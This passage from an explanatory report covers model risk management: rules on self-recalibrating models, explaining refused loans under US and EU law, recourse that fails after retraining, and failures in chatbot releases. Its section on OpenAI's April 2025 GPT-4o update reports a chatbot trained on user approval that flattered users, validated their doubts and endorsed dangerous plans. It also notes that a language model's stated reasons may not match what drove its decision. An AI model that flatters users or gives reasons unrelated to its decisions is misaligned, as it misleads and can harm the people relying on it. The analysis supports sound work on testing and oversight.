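SR 26-2 says validation frequency should reflect how often and how much a model changes, but it has no specific test for a model that adjusts itself. The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, does have one. It sets out principles for banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. One principle covers dynamic recalibration, in which a model regularly updates its own settings from new data. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) explains that firms should assess the sum of these changes over a long enough period to see whether they need to intervene.

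Suppose a bank requires a new validation whenever an update changes the predicted default rate of a typical applicant by more than 0.5 percentage points. The model recalibrates every month and raises the prediction by 0.1 points each time. No single update triggers a validation, but after a year the prediction has risen from 4.0% to 5.2%. If the bank added up the changes instead, it would order a validation in the sixth month, when the total reaches 0.6 points.

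The UK rule also uses a fixed baseline, but it leads to an assessment and does not automatically block the update. This suits lending because the economy may really have become riskier and the new prediction may be correct. Validators then have to find out whether the model has followed real defaults or drifted away from them. The rule lets the bank choose the length of the period, and a bank that chose three months would have seen a total change of only 0.3 points.

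Singapore's guidelines have the widest scope. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, issued them on October 7, 2026, and that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They include the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and they let firms match their controls to the risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight do not apply until October 2027, and those for controls over a system's life cycle do not apply until October 2028. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the central bank plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agentic AI would be useful.

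## Refused loans: explaining decisions when the model is retrained

Back-tests and drift measures evaluate a credit model's results over thousands of loans, but a refused applicant cares about one decision. Both US and EU law give the applicant some right to learn the reasons for that decision. Those reasons depend on which version of the model made it, and the lender may replace that version before the applicant has had time to act on the reasons.

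### The notice a US lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant they have 60 days to ask for them. It cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

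The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would find it odd. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

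A lawful notice can therefore be of limited use for finding errors. Someone who has never missed a payment will recognise "missed payments" as a mistake, but someone who missed one probably won't realise that their file wrongly shows two, because the lender can leave out the number.

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that these duties apply even when a lender uses a black-box model whose reasons are hard to identify. The CFPB (2023) added that ticking reasons on a sample form was not enough if they were inaccurate. It has since withdrawn both documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records the withdrawal of the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 document.

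The rule that the circulars interpreted is still in force. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three main changes, all on other matters, such as ending liability for practices that are neutral on paper but harm one group more. A lender with a complex model must still give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, although the plainest official statement of that duty has been withdrawn.

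### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet could owe her an explanation even though it was the operator that refused her. According to Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, an earlier ruling treats a credit score as a decision in itself when another business "draws strongly" on it.

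The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, and the complexity of the system does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

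If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in advance.

The information CK received did not match the decision. It suggested that her credit standing was very good and stated that the company had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The CJEU held that the company would have to explain the discrepancy if the Austrian court confirmed it.

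An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. That check would be hard to apply to a model that changes often. A lender that retrained monthly would use about twelve versions over that year, and an applicant's score would be comparable only with others from the same version.

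The US duty also covers refusals by human loan officers, while this GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. The EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation.

### One refusal explained in two ways

Suppose a lender uses this model and approves anyone who scores at least 10:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40 thousand and two missed payments scores 0.5 × 40 − 10 × 2 = 0, so the lender refuses the loan.

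Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the gap between this score and a comparison score among the inputs. The average applicant has an income of 50 and 0.5 missed payments, and scores 20. The gap of −20 divides as follows:

- **Income:** 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5
- **Missed payments:** −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15

In general, the calculation starts from the average applicant and replaces one value at a time with the real applicant's, noting how much the score changes. It repeats this for every order and averages the results. Order makes no difference in this model, but it does when inputs interact. If the model also deducted 6 points from anyone with an income below 45 and more than one missed payment, whichever value was replaced last would trigger the deduction. Replacing income first would give changes of −5 for income and −21 for missed payments. Replacing missed payments first would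 give −11 for income and −15 for missed payments. The averages are −8 for income and −18 for missed payments, so the deduction is split equally between the two inputs.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Here the original model would have approved the applicant at an income of 60, because 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10. It would also have approved the applicant with one missed payment instead of two, but the applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so the lender might mention only income.

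Both explanations are correct, though missed payments dominate the first and do not appear in the second. Shapley values are a natural source for the ranked reasons in a US notice. The counterfactual is closer to what the CJEU suggested.

### What applicants, validators and regulators need

The applicant, the bank's independent validators and a regulator have different uses for an explanation of the same refusal:

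| Recipient | Main question | What the lender could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why was I refused, and is my file correct? | The main reasons, the data used, and the income at which the model would have approved the loan |
| Validator | Does the model use its inputs sensibly for all applicants? | The weights, the training data, and tests of how stable the reasons are |
| Regulator or court | Was the explanation true of the model that made the decision? | The stored model, the inputs, the notice, and a way to rerun the decision |

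A validator also needs to know whether an input helps to predict default, not just how much it moves the score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. In its example, 10% of people with otherwise identical records default, but learning about one applicant's card debt raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and the logarithm of that factor measures what the card data added.

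If two inputs record the same late payment, either is redundant given the other, so a validator might ask the developers to remove one. The lender would still have to tell a refused applicant about the late payment, because the model used it to score the application.

### The main reason can depend on the comparison

Shapley values change with the person or group chosen for comparison. The commentary to Regulation B accepts at least two comparison groups for selecting the reasons for a refusal: all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the example, applicants who just passed might have averages of 54 for income and 1.7 for missed payments, which give a score of 10. When the refused applicant is compared with them, income contributes −7 and missed payments −3. The main reason for the refusal changes from missed payments to income, although the applicant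 and the model are the same.

Sudjianto and Burakov found this effect in a simulation with a more complex model. One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The late payment was the main reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When the comparison group was people who had passed despite similar late payments, and who used 27% of their available credit on average, the main reason was the applicant's higher credit use.

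Neither comparison is wrong, so a lender has some freedom to choose the more convenient reason. It would have much less freedom if it fixed the comparison group in advance and its validators checked how often another reasonable group would change the main reason.

### Advice that fails after retraining

A year later the lender retrains the model, and the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The applicant has raised their income to 60, but their score is now 0.4 × 60 − 20 = 4, and the lender refuses again. Approval now requires an income of 75.

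The Shapley values for the first application barely change under the new model, from −5 and −15 to −4 and −15. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) monitors explanations over time by retraining a credit model every year and comparing the average importance of each input using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the relative importance of the inputs is unchanged. For the two pairs of values here, it is 0.998. This kind of monitoring can detect a model that has begun to rely on different inputs, but it would miss the broken advice.

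Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made the first systematic study of the problem. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it refused, retrained the same type of model on newer or corrected data, and checked whether people who had followed the advice exactly would now pass. One test used 900 German credit records and a corrected version of the same dataset. They compared a method that looks for the smallest change with one that recommends only values already found in the data:

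| Type of model | Accuracy, old and new version | Failed advice, smallest change | Failed advice, values in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71%, 75% | 4% | 8% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 73%, 73% | 37% | 35% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 74%, 75% | 24% | 8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 63%, 69% | 0% | 100% |
| Larger neural network | 66%, 67% | 0% | 0% |

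The random forest was exactly as accurate after the update, but more than a third of its advice no longer worked. A validator who checked only accuracy would have missed this.

These figures are not good estimates of what a bank should expect, because the dataset is small and the update corrected errors in old records rather than adding another year of loans. The models also ranked differently on data about bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, where more than 96% of the advice from logistic regression failed with either method, compared with under 1% for gradient-boosted trees. The study does establish that failure rates can be very high and that a lender has to measure its own.

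Rawal and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the threshold. An income of 60,000 gave the applicant exactly the required 10 points. Advice to reach 75,000 would still have worked after the update, but the applicant would have needed 15,000 more than the original model required. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) presents a method of searching for advice that is likely to remain valid when the model changes.

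### Advice that fails for other reasons

Advice can become outdated even if the lender doesn't change the model. If the applicant gains 20,000 in income from a second job but a recession cuts their main salary by 5,000, their income ends up at 55,000, and the original model gives them 7.5 points.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated this using loan data with added trends and seasonal swings. They kept the model fixed and varied how long people took to follow the advice. With a standard counterfactual method, the share of advice that worked fell from 92% at first to 46% after ten time steps and 13% after fifty. With a method that forecast how applicants' circumstances would change, the share fell only from 82% to 72% after fifty steps, but results varied widely between runs. The researchers could not test either method on real people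 who had reapplied, because banks rarely share such records.

The advice can also fail because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers and has learned that strong candidates are active on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, the next model gives it no weight, and those who followed the advice are rejected again. A master's degree in software engineering would probably keep its value, because studying for it improves skill.

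A lender could make a similar mistake by advising people to ask for a higher card limit, which lowers the share of credit they use without reducing their debt. Advice to pay down the debt should be more likely to stay valid when the model is retrained. In simulations by König and colleagues, advice to change only the causes of a good outcome stayed valid under a wide range of conditions, while standard counterfactual advice often failed. But to give such advice, a lender has to know what causes default, and a prediction model does not provide that information.

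The simplest protection is to describe a counterfactual accurately, as in "On March 3, our model would have approved you at an income of 60,000", which remains true after any update. If the lender instead writes "You will be approved at 60,000", it makes a promise that it can keep only by honouring the old version's threshold for a set period. If income has become a weaker sign of repayment, the lender then knowingly makes some riskier loans, though it can limit their number by keeping the period short. A US notice that lists only reasons makes no such promise, but it gives the applicant less information about what to change.

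### Decisions that flip between equally good models

Retraining can reverse a loan decision even if the applicant's circumstances and the lending market have not changed. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases in which models are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for some individuals.

Accuracy alone puts only a loose limit on how often a model and its replacement disagree. When two models give different yes-or-no predictions about whether someone will default, exactly one of them is wrong. A model with 90% accuracy and its replacement with 91% could therefore disagree about as many as 19% of applicants, if the update corrected all of the old model's errors (10%) and introduced new errors on another 9%.

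*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) measured the actual rate with neural networks. It simulated a large update by comparing a model trained on half the data with one trained on all of it, and a small update by using 95% of the data instead of half. It also trained models that differed only in the random choices made during training, and counted the people for whom any two models gave different predictions. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

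| Data | Disagreement from random choices alone | Flipped by a large update | Flipped by a small update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Mortgages (244,107 records) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

For a lender with 10,000 applicants, a flip rate of 2.9% means 290 people would get a different decision because of a small update. Some of those changes correct earlier mistakes, but with no overall gain in accuracy, roughly as many create new ones.

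Lenders can identify many of these people in advance by training several versions of the model and noting where they disagree. With a second type of network, designed to take account of its own uncertainty, this approach found 81% to 91% of the decisions that a small update later flipped. However, it also marked 10% to 14% of all the people in the test data as unstable, and that type of network generally flipped more decisions than the first. A version that needs less computation trains only one extra model. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), this predicted flips better than a single model's own uncertainty on every chemistry dataset tried, though credit data may behave differently. A lender could send the unstable cases to a loan officer before refusing them.

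The reasons in a notice can also change by chance. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781. They then ranked the inputs by importance using SHAP, a common tool for estimating Shapley values. The rankings were stable for the strongest and weakest inputs but not for those in the middle. Because Lin and Wang averaged importance over all accounts, they did not directly measure how the reasons in individual notices change, but their results suggest that the first of four reasons is more likely to survive retraining than the third or fourth.

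### Tests of an explanation can disagree

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved for a particular person. US law effectively requires this, but researchers measure it in several ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three common measures:

- **Infidelity** compares the changes in score that an explanation predicts with the actual changes when the inputs vary.
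- **Sufficiency** tests whether the inputs named in the explanation are enough, without the others, to produce the same output.
- **Comprehensiveness** tests how much the output changes when those inputs are removed.

They proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, the last two can conflict if a lender refuses anyone who has either a bankruptcy or more than three missed payments. For an applicant with both, "bankruptcy" passes the sufficiency test because it would have led to refusal by itself, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the lender would still refuse the applicant without it.

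A good score for "faithfulness" therefore means little unless the lender names the measure and justifies it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, and found that the disclosure rules supported some of its choices but left others open. In the bankruptcy example, the ban on leaving out a principal reason points towards listing both factors. A counterfactual that removed only one of them would be false.

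### Reasons written by language models

A language model can play several roles in a loan decision, and each needs a different check. If it only turns stored Shapley values into readable sentences, software can verify that every reason in the letter matches one of the largest contributions. If it supplies the credit model with an income figure, as in the earlier bank-statement example, it may misread a statement, and a notice that lists only "income" would name the correct factor without revealing the error. The lender can expose such an error by including the income figure in the notice.

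The hardest case is a language model that judges the application itself. When asked for its reasons, it generates more text, which can be plausible without describing what determined the answer. If the model attributes a refusal to a short employment history, the lender can change the history from one year to ten, leave everything else the same, and run both versions many times. If approvals rise from 10% of runs to 80%, the stated reason clearly mattered. If they rise only to 12%, a refusal letter giving that reason would probably mislead the applicant, unless another factor was also enough for refusal. The lender should also change details that the model did not mention, such as the applicant's name or postcode. If approvals change, the stated reasons are incomplete, and the lender may also have a discrimination problem.

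The lender has to repeat these tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. Ordinary software tests do not replace them. *CredWise* (2026), a prototype that uses AI agents in credit assessment, includes 45 test cases that check whether requests reach the right component, 28 for finding the right policy, and six for database queries. A system could pass all 79 and still give an applicant a reason that had no effect on the decision.

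### Records needed to explain an old decision

If the refused applicant complains a year later, the lender cannot rely on its current model. The retrained version would show that approval required an income of 75, when the true figure at the time was 60. Even with the old model, the lender could get the Shapley values wrong by using today's average applicant. If average income has risen from 50 to 60, the contribution of income comes out as −10 instead of −5. To reproduce the original explanation, the lender needs to keep:

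- the exact version of the model and of the software that prepared its inputs
- the applicant's data as they stood at the time, including any values the lender filled in or corrected
- the approval threshold and any manual adjustment
- the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group
- the notice that the applicant received

For a language model, the records should also include the prompt, any documents or tools it used, and its full output. Even these may not be enough if an outside provider hosts the model and later withdraws it, because the lender can no longer rerun the case. The lender would have to run any tests of the stated reasons while that version was still available, and keep the results.

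### Readable models or explanations added afterwards

A lender can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. In a traditional scorecard, each characteristic adds or subtracts a set number of points, and the total is the score. The lender can explain a decision from those points, without relying on a separate tool that estimates what the model did and may get it wrong.

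The case for complex models is that they can weigh the same fact differently depending on the rest of an applicant's file. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a conventional scorecard assigns one risk value to using 85% of available credit, whether the applicant has a clean fifteen-year history or a two-year history with recent late payments. Gradient-boosted trees can assign different values in these two cases, which can improve predictions and may be fairer to the applicant with the clean history.

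A more complex model is not guaranteed to be more accurate. On the German credit data used by Rawal and colleagues, the retrained logistic regression and the boosted trees were both 75% accurate, though 900 records may be too few for a complex model to show an advantage. Readable models can still be hard to explain reliably. The invented model in this section has only two inputs and arithmetic anyone can check, yet the main reason for a refusal changed with the comparison group, and the advice based on the model failed after one update.

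A lender should use a readable model unless it can show on its own data that a complex one is worth the extra work. That depends heavily on how many loans it makes. If a complex model reduced defaults from 4.0% to 3.8%, a lender with 10,000 loans would avoid 20 defaults. At a loss of $5,000 each, that would save $100,000, which might not pay for one specialist to test the explanations. A bank with a million such loans would save $10 million and could afford a team of specialists.

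## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: a change that passed its tests

Chatbot providers often have to rely on whether users liked an answer, because they seldom get an outcome as clear as whether a borrower repaid a loan. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that trial users had liked. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the chatbot had become too eager to please.

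Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model pursues human approval above all else, for example by giving answers that the people rating them prefer but that are no better. Besides complimenting users, the April version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had started asking it for deeply personal advice.

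### What changed in training

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024 and revised several times since. For each revision, the company starts from a pre-trained base model and fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

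Engineers often test small changes separately and then combine them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

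Some invented scores illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.30 points, the thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.20, and a second change favours it by 0.15.

- With only the thumbs signal added, the honest answer leads by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.
- With only the second change, it leads by 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15.
- With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.05.

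Each change looks safe when tested separately, but together the changes train the model to flatter. Only a test that measures flattery in the model with all the changes can reveal this.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company called it an "early assessment" and did not describe any experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

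### The checks before release

OpenAI described its usual checks and, for some of them, what they had shown about this update:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
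| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Red teaming and tests for severe risks | Frontier models; red teaming also covers risky new products | No result reported |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made that work part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mainly tested how the model responded to users trying to misuse it, rather than to users sincerely asking for support with a bad decision.

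The A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old one, had a further weakness. OpenAI's measures included thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, but it had trained the new version partly on thumbs ratings. More thumbs-up would have confirmed that the training had worked, but would have provided little independent evidence that the answers were better.

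### Why the testers' doubts were overruled

Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation, cites four employees who recall that trial users of the candidate version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in extravagant language. Three employees recall that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

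OpenAI described a weaker warning. It said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed the problem in a chat channel but did not record it as a test result. Neither source is neutral, since the employees are anonymous and the company was explaining its own mistake.

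The accounts agree that OpenAI's managers launched the update despite subjective doubts about it. Its test scores were good, and the managers went ahead because trial users had responded well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also reports that management put engagement first. OpenAI did not describe its motive that way, though usage was among the things it measured.

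OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching. Testers can dislike a change in tone that most users welcome, and a company that held back every update someone found odd would release very few. But the process gave doubters little power. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block a launch, and it had no sycophancy score to compare with the A/B results. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the "biggest miss" was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule OpenAI's experts.

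OpenAI could have tested whether the doubt was justified. Staff could have written a few hundred messages in which a user describes a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions endorsed the plan. The managers could then have compared the two rates before making their decision.

### From rollout to rollback

The update was fully live for only about three days before the rollback began:

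- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** It completed the rollout, then spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback.
- **Sunday, April 27:** The problem had become clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began a full rollback to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

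The prompt change was quick because it did not require replacing the model. It was a stopgap, since instructions can discourage flattery but cannot remove what the model learned in training.

OpenAI went from a small trial to a full release in about a day, but monitoring took about two days to reveal the problem. In a slower staged release, a company gives an update to more users only after checking the results from the previous stage. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of its users over the weekend, it would still have received feedback from up to 25 million people, and the other 95% would have kept the old version.

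The Decoder reports that the rollback restored the March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the Times investigation, published in The Star, describes an early sign. That March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails cannot establish how common such conversations were. But if engineers had used the March version as the baseline for later updates, they would have treated any sycophancy in it as normal.

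### An A/B test that approves a more harmful version

A new version can win an A/B test while doing more harm than the old one. Suppose users approve of 70% of conversations with the old version and 72% with the new one. In one conversation in 100, someone seeks support for a dangerous plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. The old version endorses the plan in 10% of those conversations and the new version in 20%, so harmful agreement doubles from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 conversations.

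A common standard is to choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of conversations needed for each version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. For the two effects in the example:

- **Approval, 70% to 72%:** 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2016) / 0.02² ≈ 8,100 conversations per version
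- **Harmful agreement, 0.1% to 0.2%:** 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 conversations per version

A company that ran the test with 8,100 conversations per version would probably detect the higher approval. It would expect about 8 cases of harmful agreement from the old version and 16 from the new one, but would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference in harmful agreement.

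Even the larger figure assumes that someone checks every conversation without error. Suppose the company uses an automated grader that finds every harmful case but also wrongly flags 5 in every 1,000 harmless conversations. The measured rates are then about 6 and 7 per 1,000, and the test needs about 102,000 conversations per version.

With 500 million weekly users, OpenAI could have collected any of these samples. The more serious problem was that its A/B tests did not measure sycophancy in enough detail. A bigger test of approval alone would only have made managers more confident in the wrong decision. If users tended to press thumbs-up when the model supported a dangerous plan, the additional harmful responses would have raised the approval score slightly.

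A targeted test needs far fewer conversations. If every test conversation concerns a dangerous plan, the rates to compare are 10% and 20%, and about 200 conversations per version are enough. But somebody has to think of the problem first, and the test conversations have to resemble real ones.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Someone might enjoy the flattery for a week and make a seriously harmful decision because of it in the second month. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

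### Three faults that users noticed first

A chatbot can also get worse without any retraining. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. At first the company could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them:

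| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors | September 2 |
| Word selection | August 25–26 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | September 4–12 |

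The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the company's coding agent sent to the wrong kind of server.

The word-selection fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a similar bug. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Whether that bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

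Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small "canary" groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final answer can still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

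Users can notice a fault that barely changes the average. Suppose the wrong server lowers the share of good answers from roughly 80% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall share falls by only 0.16 percentage points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the decline would be too small for it to detect reliably. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too, and would experience nearly the whole 20-point drop. Other users would notice nothing, which fits the contradictory reports Anthropic received.

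Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. These measures may have helped with server faults, but in spring 2026 internal tests again failed to catch problems with changes to Claude Code's prompt and memory.

### Companies that build on a vendor's model

A rented model can change while its name stays the same. Some companies therefore build their products on a fixed version, often with a date in its name, which is meant to stay unchanged when a newer version comes out. This lets them test the newer version before switching.

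Using a fixed model version does not protect customers against faults in the provider's servers. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same name throughout August 2025, but its quality depended partly on where customers bought it. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these platforms. The repair took longer on Bedrock and was still incomplete there when Anthropic published its account in mid-September.

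Some products cannot be fixed in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question in ChatGPT to a faster model or to one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models. Office staff who use ChatGPT could therefore get a different kind of answer to the same question without any announced release.

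The main protection within a company's own control is a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of tasks after a change to check that what worked before still works. Suppose an insurer keeps 500 past customer questions with approved answers. The current model answers 470 correctly and the new one 475, but the new one has corrected 20 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. If one of the new errors would lead customers to believe they are covered for floods when they are not, the insurer should not switch yet. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the insurer should run each question several times before attributing an error to the new version.

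The insurer also needs to run a smaller set of questions every day, because faults and changes may come without notice. This daily check would catch a large decline but, like the bank's trial on 100 client files, could easily miss rare failures. The A/B test for harmful agreement needs 23,500 conversations for each version, which would take more than five months if the insurer has 2,000 conversations a week. The provider might replace the model before the test ended.

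Advance notice of an update gives a company time to test it, but providers don't always give notice. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT's interface at once, as Surge AI recounts, and some users who preferred GPT-4o objected strongly. A business could try to negotiate advance notice of changes, guaranteed access to the old version for a set period, and prompt reports of faults.

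Even then, a customer cannot see the provider's reward signals, server settings or internal test results. In April 2025 no customer could have known that OpenAI's testers had doubts. A customer that discovers a decline usually can't tell whether a new model, a changed prompt or a faulty server caused it. It can switch to another version or vendor, add human review, or turn the feature off, but only the provider can repair the model.

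### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would also:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to spot checks
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

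Willison had criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin". He welcomed the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure, and liked the prospect of proper release notes. But according to Slashdot's summary of the Times investigation, some AI experts were shocked that OpenAI had not fully tested for sycophancy.

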